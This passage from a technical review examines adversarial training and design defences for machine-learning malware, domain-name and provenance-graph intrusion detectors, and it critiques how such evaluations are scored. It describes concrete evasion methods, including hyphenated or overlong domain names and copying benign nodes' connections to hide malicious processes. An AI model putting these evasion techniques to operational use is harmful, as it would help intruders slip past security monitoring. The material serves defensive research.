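Even at the largest ratio, generating the 1,500 AIMED examples at 45.3 seconds each would take one machine about 19 hours. That is practical for a single round of retraining, but not for adversarial training that needs fresh examples at every step. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, so the defender would save little time by using it and gain no protection. These figures exclude the work of designing a realistic attack where none exists.

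### Direction and size

To explain why the results differed so much, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks moved each input. Let $\delta_u$ be the change made by an unrealistic attack and $\delta_r$ the change made by a realistic one to the same input. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_u, \delta_r) = \frac{\delta_u \cdot \delta_r}{\|\delta_u\|\,\|\delta_r\|}$$

It equals 1 when both changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers also defined a measure of size, which they call aggressiveness:

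$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial example, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means the attack moved the input by its original distance from that neighbour.

To protect against a realistic attack, a generic training example has to move malware in roughly the same direction in feature space as that attack, and far enough. A hypothetical detector with two features, $a$ and $b$, raises an alarm when $a + b < 1$, and a piece of malware sits at $(0,0)$. A generic attack increases $a$ and evades detection at $(1.2, 0)$. Suppose that retraining on this example changes the rule to $0.5a + b < 1$, which catches it. A realistic attack that can increase only $b$ still evades detection at $(0, 1.2)$, because the boundary has not moved in that direction. If the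 realistic attack increases $a$ instead, the new rule catches it at $(1.5, 0)$ but not at $(3, 0)$.

The next table gives the average values for each task, as a range where there was more than one dataset.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Text | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
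| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 42.26 |

The malware result fits the explanation well. A cosine of 0.39 is an angle of about 67 degrees, and AIMED moved the files thousands of times further than PGD did. AIMED also changed many features describing imported functions, while MoEvA2 changed almost nothing except how often each byte value occurred.

Similarity in direction and size explains the results for the other two tasks less well. The text attacks were about as similar to each other in direction as the botnet attacks were, and more similar in size, yet training on the unrealistic text examples gave only partial protection. On two of the three botnet datasets, FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD, but PGD training still stopped it. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to other differences. TextFooler's examples were spread more widely than DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug's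 misspellings left parts of the decision boundary uncovered. Both botnet attacks, however, made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses.

This shared feature may explain the botnet result better than the averages do. If evasion depends mainly on one feature, an optimiser can find it without using knowledge of network traffic, and training can correct the feature's influence. Evasion of the malware detector involved hundreds of features that the generic attacks changed in the wrong way or not at all. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule. A defender can calculate these measures only after obtaining some realistic examples, though even a small set could show whether generic training is worth trying.

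### Attacks missing from the training data

The results so far seem to favour training on realistic attacks, but real attackers won't necessarily use the attack the defender trained on. Tong and colleagues tested their hardened PDF detectors against five further attacks and found that training on EvadeML could give very narrow protection.

One of the five attacks, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose benign features to add. Its evasion rate was 100% against most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML, but 0% against those hardened with generic examples that kept conserved features fixed. The researchers ran MalGAN on feature vectors and did not build the PDFs. They treat it as realistic because an attacker can add features to a structure-based detector's vector by adding the corresponding objects to the PDF.

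Another attack exploited an error in PDFRate's feature extraction that prevented it from recognising certain names in the file. The attack targeted the conserved features directly, and a detector that used only those features missed every malicious document. The numeric version of PDFRate caught about 30% after training on EvadeML. The yes-or-no version caught 98% after generic hardening with the conserved features held fixed, and both versions caught 100% after plain generic hardening. The generic attack had altered so many features during training that the detectors no longer depended heavily on any few of them.

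Hardening was less successful when the features left out the relevant information. The Reverse Mimicry attack inserts malicious JavaScript into a benign document. The script can sit on a path that SL2013 and Hidost don't record, so it doesn't appear in their feature vectors. Hardening with conserved features still helped, but Tong and colleagues suggest that these omissions may make structure-based detectors inherently difficult to protect.

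### Hardening against 32 attacks on domain names

Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) ran a broader test of unseen attacks in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*. They attacked a neural network that detects malware by the domain names it generates. Unlike Pleiades, this detector classifies each name by its spelling alone. Of the 32 white-box attacks they used, 19 evaded the original detector almost every time.

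The network first turns each character into a vector. PGD and similar attacks from image recognition can alter these vectors, but the result usually matches no actual character. Drichel and colleagues therefore rounded each altered vector to the nearest character, under rules that guarantee a valid domain name. Combining five attacks on vectors with six ways of rounding gave 30 methods. The remaining two, HotFlip and MaskDGA, change characters directly. HotFlip comes from research on language models, and MaskDGA was designed to evade domain-name detectors.

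Realistic attacks are much easier to create in this setting because a malicious name doesn't have to preserve any program's behaviour, and the attacker can use almost any valid name that nobody has registered. The researchers could therefore compare training on real names with training on vectors that no name produces. They also trained detectors on both together, and repeated this with one group of attacks left out each time.

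The table gives three examples from the first of five training runs. Each figure is the share of adversarial names the detector missed, so lower is better. The PGD and Carlini-Wagner rows each use one of the rounding methods.

| Attack | No hardening | Names only | Vectors only | Both | Both, without this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80% | 61% | 31% | 29% | 46% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 25% | 96% | 25% | 24% |
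| MaskDGA | 99% | 66% | 98% | 77% | 92% |

Training on impossible vectors protected better than training on real names against this version of PGD, but gave almost no protection against the other two attacks. Joint training had the lowest average miss rate across the attacks that produced valid names. Leaving Carlini-Wagner out of the joint training made no difference to protection against it, probably because the other attacks produced similar names, but leaving out MaskDGA removed most of the protection against MaskDGA. HotFlip evaded the detector 96% of the time even when the training included it.

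Drichel and colleagues describe the hardened detector as remarkably robust against most of the attacks. They argue that malware looks up many names before it reaches its server, so a system that combines several results would still detect it. But an attacker with full access to the detector, as in these tests, could check each name in advance and use only those that pass. The researchers also note that an attacker with unlimited freedom can eventually produce names that look just like benign ones.

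Hardening didn't reduce ordinary performance in this case. The researchers tested the detectors on 373 million benign names from a company network, recorded about 17 months after the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, hardening raised the average detection rate from 69.0% to 73.3%. It also improved detection of malware families that appeared after training.

### What the adversarial names revealed

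Drichel and colleagues then looked for patterns in the names that had evaded the unhardened detector. Many contained unusually many hyphens. Hyphens were common in the benign training names but almost absent from the malicious ones, so the detector had learned to treat them as a sign that a name was benign. Many of the evading names were also longer than 40 characters, although the training data contained almost no names longer than 35.

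The researchers tested these findings with two simple attacks that needed no access to the model. One added hyphens to the names and the other made them very long. The original detector missed 99.9% of the hyphenated names and 96.0% of the long ones.

Goyal and colleagues' argument left open this kind of analysis. People studied examples produced by generic optimisers and found an evasion strategy that no longer needed an optimiser. An earlier study had used explanation methods to look for biases in the same type of detector and had missed these two. However, both biases come from the training data, not from the way the detector represents a name, so a designer could correct them by collecting different data, without changing the architecture.

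Joint hardening reduced the miss rates to 40.0% for hyphenated names and 2.4% for long ones, although the researchers had not trained on either attack. Training on generic examples therefore fixed much of the weakness without a diagnosis. The diagnosis was still useful because it provided a specific test, which showed that a substantial part of the hyphen problem remained.

### Training on learned attack policies

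The more recent *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains detectors on realistic attacks but aims to make the examples more varied. Its attack learns a policy by reinforcement learning. At each step, the policy uses the current features of a malicious Android app to choose between submitting the app to the detector and changing it further. Each change inserts a piece of code taken from a benign app, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on DREBIN. The researchers know how each piece affects the features, so they can run the experiments on feature vectors without building every app.

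The policy carried over to other detectors much better than the examples it produced. McFadden and colleagues trained it on one detector and used it against others, in experiments covering seven detector designs and three feature sets. Within 20 submissions per app, it evaded the target detector for 78.8% of malware samples. Apps that had evaded the first detector evaded the target only 43.3% of the time when resubmitted unchanged. The comparison favours the policy, since it can try again after a failure, but its success rate passed that of the unchanged apps after about three submissions on average. This supports Goyal and colleagues' point that a single adversarial example is not a strategy, and shows that a machine can learn a strategy without anyone studying the detector's design.

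To harden each detector, the researchers gave the attack full access to it. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attack policy against the current detector, collected every example that evaded it during training, and retrained the detector on those examples. They compared this with training on examples from Pierazzi and colleagues' method, which always adds the code that lowers the detector's score most. The table shows average evasion rates across the seven detectors.

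| Training examples from | Evasion by a learned policy | Evasion by the greedy method |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policies | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy method | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on learned policies protected the detectors against both attacks, but training on the greedy method left them vulnerable to the policies. For a random forest, training on the greedy method reduced that method's success rate to 7.8%, but a learned policy still succeeded 77.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the greedy method choosing the same few pieces of code repeatedly, whereas a policy tries many combinations as it trains. Realistic examples can therefore give poor protection if they cover only a narrow part of what an attacker can do, as Tong and colleagues found with EvadeML.

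The better protection reduced ordinary accuracy at first. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month of testing, it averaged 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after greedy training and 74.8 after training on learned policies. Over three years, as apps changed, the order reversed, with unhardened detectors averaging 26.7 and those trained on learned policies averaging 29.5.

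These scores are all low because detectors become outdated, but routine updates can undo the hardening. When McFadden and colleagues updated the hardened detectors each month with new labelled apps, the average F1 score rose to 47.9, but evasion by a fixed white-box policy increased from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding new adversarial examples at each update kept evasion at 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0. The policy didn't adapt to the updated detectors, so a persistent attacker would probably evade detection more often than these figures suggest.

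McFadden and colleagues did not test training on generic examples, so their experiment can't show how it would compare. The SaTML 2025 competition scored detectors separately on altered vectors and modified apps, which is useful here because a detector that resists one may not resist the other.

The most serious limitation appeared when the attacker had code that was not used in training. The researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time with a learned policy, but one with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. After greedy training, the rate with the full collection was 96.1%. The new pieces, like the old ones, were benign code added to a malicious app. The detectors had apparently learned to discount the code they had seen in training, but other benign code could still outweigh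 the malicious features, the same weakness Pierazzi and colleagues had exploited in DREBIN.

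## Do design changes aimed at a known flaw hold up?

Adversarial training changes what a detector learns, but defenders can also change the detector's design. Goyal and colleagues suggested two such changes based on their study of provenance-graph detectors. A detector could classify individual nodes instead of whole graphs, so that activity elsewhere on the machine can't dilute an attack. It could also tie each activity to its root cause, so that a chain of new processes can't hide where the activity came from.

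### Classifying nodes instead of graphs

Instead of summarising a machine's activity in one vector, a node-level detector gives each process, file and network connection $v$ its own score $s(v)$. It raises an alarm if any score exceeds the threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_v s(v) > \tau$$

Benign nodes added in a distant part of the graph don't affect a malicious node's score, and adding more scores can't lower their maximum. The filler that defeated StreamSpot should therefore have no effect here, however much is added.

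A node-level detector still needs context to judge whether a node is out of place. A process that reads a password file may be a login program or an intruder's tool, and the difference lies in what surrounds it. The score $s(v)$ therefore depends on the node's neighbours, in a different way for each of these four detectors:

- Flash encodes names, file paths, event types and the order of events. Several graph neural networks then predict from a node's surroundings whether it is a process, a file or something else, and Flash flags the node if none of them gets its type right.
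- Threatrace makes a similar prediction from the number of events of each type that enter and leave a node. It also flags nodes when the prediction is uncertain.
- Magic learns an embedding for each node from the types of nodes and events around it, and flags nodes that lie far from the nearest benign ones.
- NodLink examines only processes. It combines embeddings of a process's command line, files and network connections, and flags the process if a model trained on benign processes reconstructs the result poorly.

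All four summarise a neighbourhood, and an intruder can add to a neighbourhood as well as to a graph. If a detector averages the vectors of a node's neighbours, connecting a malicious node to benign ones dilutes its original context, much as the dummy functions in *PhantomCall* diluted a program's code. This takes few new connections when the node has few neighbours. If it has two, adding six benign neighbours cuts the original pair's weight in the average to a quarter.

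### Copying the context of a benign node

Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban tested this weakness in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (2026) with an attack called Contorter. For each malicious node, Contorter finds a benign node of the same type with a similar embedding and gives the malicious node matching connections, leaving the original attack in place. In the main experiments, the attacker has the logs, knows the detector and can check whether each node still raises an alarm.

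The researchers ran Contorter against the four detectors on seven recordings from DARPA exercises. Average recall, the share of malicious nodes that a detector finds, fell from about 80% to 21%. The researchers report this drop of 59 percentage points as a 59% reduction. Recall fell to zero in 12 of the 28 combinations of detector and recording.

The average combines two groups of recordings whose results differ greatly. E3 is an exercise recorded in four environments, and OpTC, the simulated company network described earlier, supplied three attacks.

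| Detector | Recall after attack, E3 | Points lost | Recall after attack, OpTC | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 7% | 86 | 18% | 11 |
| NodLink | 11% | 73 | 3% | 63 |
| Threatrace | 12% | 86 | 72% | 6 |
| Magic | 2% | 98 | 61% | 14 |

Threatrace and Magic barely worked on OpTC even before Contorter changed anything, which helps explain why they look robust there. On the first OpTC attack, Threatrace flagged 92% of the malicious nodes and about 91% of the benign ones. On the second, Magic flagged 92% of the malicious nodes and 80% of the benign ones. It is hard to evade a detector that flags nearly everything, but its alerts are useless to an analyst. Flash, by contrast, found only about 29% of the malicious nodes on OpTC before any changes. Nasr and colleagues also point out that OpTC offers fewer and less varied benign nodes to copy and records richer information about each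 node.

Other results fit the explanation that the added connections dilute a neighbourhood. Malicious processes averaged about 11 connections on the E3 host Cadets and about four on the E3 hosts Theia and Trace. NodLink's recall fell to zero on Theia and Trace but was still 26% on Cadets. Hiding every malicious process on Theia took 15 added connections per process, while the best result on Cadets took about 100.

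The attacker also has to choose the connections well. When Contorter could copy from nodes of a different type, detection recall rose by 39 points on average. Except on StreamSpot, adding connections lowered the anomaly score only up to a point, after which the number of connections itself looked abnormal.

### A robustness test that left out part of the attack

Nasr and colleagues compared Contorter with two versions of Goyal and colleagues' approach against Flash. Both versions connect malicious nodes to randomly chosen benign ones. The first follows the robustness test that Flash's developers released with their code. It changes the graph but doesn't update each node's description, which in Flash includes the names and events connected with that node. The second also updates the description, as real activity would.

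On Cadets, Flash's recall stayed at 100% under the first version and fell to zero under the second. The earlier test made Flash look robust on this host because it left out part of what an intruder's activity would change. Both versions succeeded on Theia, and both failed on Trace.

Averaged over eight datasets, Contorter reduced Flash's recall to 8%, while the second version of the older attack reduced it to 43%. In their summary, Nasr and colleagues report that Contorter needed about seven times fewer added edges than earlier attacks. Their detailed results show about six times fewer than the first version and 25 times fewer than the second. The figure of 25 falls to about three without Trace, where the older attack added 24 million edges and still failed. On the three OpTC attacks, the two methods added similar numbers of edges, and the older one reduced recall further on two of them.

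The attack doesn't depend entirely on inside knowledge. In another test, the attacker didn't know which detector was running and couldn't query it, so Contorter chose benign nodes using only their type and number of connections. Recall still fell by an average of 38 points across the listed results, although the paper's text gives 41. The drop varied widely, with Flash losing all its recall on Trace and none on Cadets.

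Whether an intruder could carry out the changes is less certain. On a Windows test machine, 80.6% of the proposed events ran successfully, but the test did not measure whether Flash then missed the attack. The conference reviewers also objected that the researchers had no way to check the added edges against real constraints such as file permissions.

Node-level classification removed the flaw it targeted, because padding far from the attack no longer helps and the intruder has to disguise each malicious node separately. But the intruder can still dilute the summary of each node's neighbourhood, as they previously could with the summary of the whole graph. Contorter added about 94,000 edges on Cadets, slightly more than the 80,000 that Goyal and colleagues needed to hide a DARPA intrusion from StreamSpot. That is only about seven edges per malicious node, because a neighbourhood is much smaller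 than a graph.

### Linking activity to its root cause

Classifying nodes doesn't solve the problem of limited depth, because a graph neural network with $L$ layers computes each node's vector only from nodes up to $L$ steps away.

R-CAID, a detector that Goyal and two colleagues presented in 2024, changes the graph before the network processes it. Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) describe this step in *PIDSMAKER* as constructing a pseudo-graph that connects nodes to their root causes. A root cause that was 20 steps away is then one step away, so lengthening the chain no longer pushes it out of range.

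The intruder can't change the origin either, because it lies in the past, but this assumes that nobody has altered the log. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, checked 38 papers on provenance-based detectors and found that 28 make this assumption, either by trusting the recorded evidence or by leaving its manipulation out of scope.

Linking a node to its root cause helps only if the root cause distinguishes malicious activity from benign activity. When a harmless download and a malicious one both trace back to the same browser, the link gives them the same origin. The encoding can also weaken the link's effect. If a detector averages the root cause's vector with those of the node's other neighbours, added connections can dilute it.

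R-CAID's code isn't public, so Bilot and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) tested that version on three hosts using attack detection precision, which averages the share of attack campaigns found over different levels of precision and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The rebuilt R-CAID averaged 0.10 on Cadets, with individual runs between 0.01 and 0.34, and close to zero on the other two hosts. On Theia, it gave no score to 25 of the 118 malicious nodes, so it could not flag them.

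The weak results may come from the reconstruction. Bilot and colleagues warn that small differences in implementation or tuning can skew such comparisons. The scores also measure ordinary detection. Nasr and colleagues did not run Contorter on R-CAID, so their results don't show whether linking nodes to root causes would have stopped it.

### Teaching the encoder to ignore manipulation

In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the neighbourhood summary and tried to make it insensitive to tampering. Their detector, MirGuard, creates altered versions of each training graph by adding or removing nodes and edges, and by swapping features between nodes of the same type. Rules exclude impossible events, such as a file connecting to a network address.

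MirGuard then learns to give two altered versions of the same graph similar embeddings, and unrelated graphs different ones. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the vectors of the two versions, and the sum runs over the vectors $p_k$ they are compared with, training minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_i,p_j)/T)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_i,p_k)/T)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $T$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches. This method is called contrastive learning. To detect attacks, MirGuard clusters the embeddings of benign activity and flags anything too far from the nearest cluster centre.

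The approach involves a trade-off. A real attack also changes the graph, so an encoder that ignores too much will miss it. Sang and colleagues found that ordinary performance and robustness both rose and then fell as they altered more of each training graph, and they settled on altering half.

They tested five kinds of manipulation. Three change the graph during detection, by adding edges between malicious and benign nodes, by making the features of malicious nodes resemble those of benign ones, or by doing both. The other two tamper with the training data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when the attack adds edges at different rates. The scores without an attack match those the paper reports for Cadets.

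| Detector | No attack | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatrace | 95.4 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 75.6 |
| Magic | 99.7 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 74.5 |
| Flash | 97.8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 82.8 |
| MirGuard | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 97.2 |

MirGuard lost less than four points in every attack. Its F1 score averaged 94.4% over all 15 combinations of attack and rate.

Some of the F1 scores for the older detectors can't be right. Under the 50% attack, the paper gives Magic a precision of 33.4% and an F1 score of 53.3%. At that precision, the F1 score could not exceed about 50.1% even if Magic caught every malicious node. Several other entries have the same problem, so the exact margin between MirGuard and its competitors is uncertain.

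Sang and colleagues also replaced the contrastive encoder with three alternatives and repeated the combined attack. The F1 score was 96% with the original encoder and between 64% and 84% with the others, which supports the claim that contrastive training contributes to the robustness. The MalConv experiments lacked this kind of comparison. Training with only feature swaps still gave an AUC of 96.3 against added edges, so the benefit extends somewhat beyond the exact changes used in training.

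However, none of the five attacks was adapted to MirGuard. They alter a fixed share of nodes or edges without using its embeddings or cluster centres, and they resemble the alterations it was trained on. Earlier defences did well in tests like these and then failed against attackers who took the defence into account. Contorter would be a harder test because it chooses connections using the target's own embeddings, but Nasr and colleagues did not test it on MirGuard.

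### Detectors whose score can't fall

A defender can also rule out additive attacks by making the detector monotonic, so that its malware score never falls when any of its features increases. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives the conditions under which such a detector resists every attack of a given kind, however large the change.

Write $P \preceq_M P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using a set of permitted edits $M$. Let $\varphi$ be the feature mapping, $f$ the classifier and $\tau$ the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Suppose that the permitted edits can never lower a feature and that $f$ is monotonic. For any detected program $P$ with $P \preceq_M P'$, the proof takes two lines:

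$$\varphi(P) \leq \varphi(P') \quad \text{because no permitted edit lowers a feature,}$$

$$f(\varphi(P')) \geq f(\varphi(P)) \geq \tau \quad \text{because } f \text{ is monotonic.}$$

The detector therefore still flags the edited program. If the attacker can only add content and every feature counts content, the attack fails by definition.

In the constructed example, the rule that counts unfamiliar substructures meets both conditions, but the rule based on their share doesn't, because padding lowers the share. The paper makes the same objection to byte histograms in malware detectors, since adding text made of other bytes lowers the proportion of any one byte. Node-level detectors only partly meet the conditions. Adding a distant node can't lower the highest score in the graph, but adding a connection can lower the score of the node it touches, which is how Contorter succeeds.

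#### Every robust detector has a monotonic form

The paper also proves a converse. If a detector is robust against the edits in $M$, there are functions $g$ and $h$ such that

$$f \circ \varphi = (f \circ h) \circ (g \circ \varphi)$$

where $f \circ h$ is monotonic. The function $g$ converts the original features into new ones that the attacker's edits can't lower. In this sense, every robust detector is a monotonic detector built on suitable features.

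The result gives limited practical help because it shows that suitable features exist without showing how to find them before the detector is robust. For example, one valid choice of $g$ is the detector's own verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, which by assumption the attacker can't lower from 1 to 0.

The paper's second method, ERDALT, tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. Suppose that an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one. The count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so the features are not safe individually, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT learns combinations of this kind with a linear layer and feeds them into a monotonic classifier. If each edit $i$ changes the features by $\delta_i$, and the linear layer $A$ satisfies $A\delta_i \geq 0$ for all of them, any sequence of edits gives

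$$A\varphi(P') - A\varphi(P) = \sum_i A\delta_i \geq 0$$

and the score can't fall. The guarantee holds only if training covers every change the attacker's edits can produce. In practice, the defender has only examples, so ERDALT's robustness is an experimental result.

#### The price in accuracy

The researchers compared ordinary and monotonic models on Windows malware, using two feature sets. One contains 40 features, such as the number of imported functions, that they chose because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to reduce. The other is EMBER, an earlier version of EMBER2024. They ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. The table shows the AUC on ordinary data and the share of samples that resisted every attack.

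| Model | AUC, chosen features | Resisted | AUC, EMBER | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 100% | 91.6 | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0 | 100% | 87.4 | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0% | 97.5 | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 | 100% | 92.7 | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5% | 96.2 | 81.0% |

Making a model monotonic lowered its AUC by 16 to 21 points on the chosen features. One reason is that a monotonic detector can't treat anything an attacker could add as a sign of harmlessness, even when it is a useful one in ordinary files. Monotonicity added almost no protection against these eight attacks, because ordinary models using the same features already resisted them nearly every time. The guarantee that monotonicity provides matters for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

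On EMBER features, the monotonic models were less accurate and less robust than the ordinary ones. An attacker can lower the values of many EMBER features, so the first condition fails and there is no guarantee. This is good evidence that the choice of features contributed more to robustness than the choice of classifier.

In another experiment that supports this conclusion, the researchers used 1,033 adversarial examples to find and remove every EMBER feature that any of the attacks had lowered. An ordinary random forest trained on the remaining features resisted all the attacks, with an AUC of 95.2, only one point below its result on the full feature set. ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0 and resisted 96% of the time. Its linear layer alone resisted 91% of the time and its monotonic classifier alone 71.5%, so the learned features accounted for most of the resistance here too. But the researchers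 didn't test these defences on a kind of attack left out of the examples, and experiments described earlier showed that protection against unfamiliar attacks can be much weaker.

#### Attacks outside the guarantee

The guarantee for the 40 chosen features covers attackers without access to the malware's source code, which, according to the paper, describes many criminals who buy malware as a service. Malware writers can remove an imported function or restructure the program, which lowers feature values that the proof assumes can't decrease. The guarantee also doesn't cover replacing one function with another unless the features treat the two as equivalent. It doesn't help with malware that the detector missed from the start, and a detector with an AUC of 69 misses much more of it at a given false-alarm rate.

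Provenance graphs would pose a further problem because they keep growing. If ordinary activity adds anything to a score that can only rise, the score will eventually pass a fixed threshold on a busy machine. The counting rule had the same problem on long benign traces.

### What a recall or precision figure counts

Any claim that a redesigned detector is more robust depends on how researchers measured detection before and after the attack. Moon and colleagues audited nine released provenance detectors and found that the same alarms can produce very different scores.

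In their test, Threatrace raised 994 alarms on Cadets. Only seven were on nodes in Threatrace's own list of attack nodes, a precision of 0.7%. The published precision is above 90% because the detector's scoring method also credits nearby alarms. Every listed node within two steps of an alarm counts as correctly detected, and false alarms within two steps of a listed node are ignored. Under this rule, the 994 alarms produce 12,847 correct detections and a precision of 93.8%.

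The list of malicious nodes matters just as much. Threatrace's list for Cadets has 12,852 entries, while the list created for the detector Orthrus has 46. Magic's precision on Cadets is 94.4% with the first list and below 0.1% with the second. Moon and colleagues don't claim to know which list is correct.

Both choices affect the results for Contorter. Nasr and colleagues set out to hide 12,852 nodes on Cadets, and they counted a malicious node as found if the detector flagged it or an immediate neighbour. Under that rule, a few hundred alarms can produce a recall near 100%, and suppressing those alarms can bring it to zero. The attack would still have hidden the intrusion, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how many malicious nodes the detector had identified directly. The attack might also need far fewer than 94,000 edges if the intruder had to disguise only the 46 nodes on the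 shorter list.

The way an evaluator sets the threshold can change the kind of failure an evaluation reports. According to Moon and colleagues, Magic's released code uses the attack labels in the test data to set a threshold that reaches a target recall. If an evaluator resets the threshold this way after an attack, recall stays high by construction and the damage appears as false alarms. This may explain the odd F1 scores that Sang and colleagues reported, which imply that Magic still caught practically every malicious node while its precision collapsed. Nasr and colleagues reported the opposite on Cadets, with a recall of zero and no increase in false alarms. The two attacks also differ, so the threshold may explain only part of the difference in results.

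A common way to set a threshold without attack labels is to use the highest score seen in a benign validation period. If that period contains $N$ nodes and later benign activity is similar, each new benign node has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of exceeding the threshold. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how much validation data the defender collected. For one trained model, Moon and colleagues raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464 just by using a smaller sample of the validation data.

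Padding can also make a detector appear more resistant to an attack than it is. If an intruder adds activity to a malicious process and that activity triggers an alarm, the evaluation records the process as detected, even though the detector may have missed everything the process did as part of the original attack. Moon and colleagues therefore recommend tracking original and added events separately.

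#### An input that the design didn't mention

Published descriptions of a design can also be incomplete. Velox is a detector with a simple linear encoder that is supposed to read only fixed attributes of each node, such as its type or name. Its good results, like those of Zhao and Hassan's detector without a graph encoder, suggested that a detector may not need to model graph patterns. Moon and colleagues found an error in the released code. For a node that both starts and receives events, the code multiplied the attributes by

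$$1 + \frac{1}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of times the node received an event in the current batch. The encoder was therefore reading part of the graph's structure after all.

In a version of Velox that used only node types, correcting the error reduced average attack detection precision from 0.220 to 0.001 on Cadets and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on Theia. Other versions remained competitive after the correction, so the broader conclusion about graph encoders may still hold. But an intruder can raise $d$ by adding events. An analyst looking for flaws in the published design would have missed this dependence, although a generic attack on the running code might have exploited it.

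#### Performance outside the benchmarks

The experiments on these redesigned detectors rely mostly on public recordings, chiefly from DARPA exercises. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Magic, Flash, NodLink, Orthrus and a fifth detector, Kairos, on data from two commercial security services. They used two attacks on real customers, one that mined cryptocurrency and one that stole information. The average AUC was 61 for the first and 57 for the second, where random guessing scores 50. Individual detectors scored between 39 and 94.

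Real machines were also much less predictable than the recordings. In the E3 data, more than 96% of processes had under 20% unfamiliar activity. On a real machine, only about 65% did, and for about a fifth of processes all the activity was unfamiliar. When benign activity changed frequently, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23% of it. The two real attacks had not been modified to evade these detectors, and evading some of them would not have required it.
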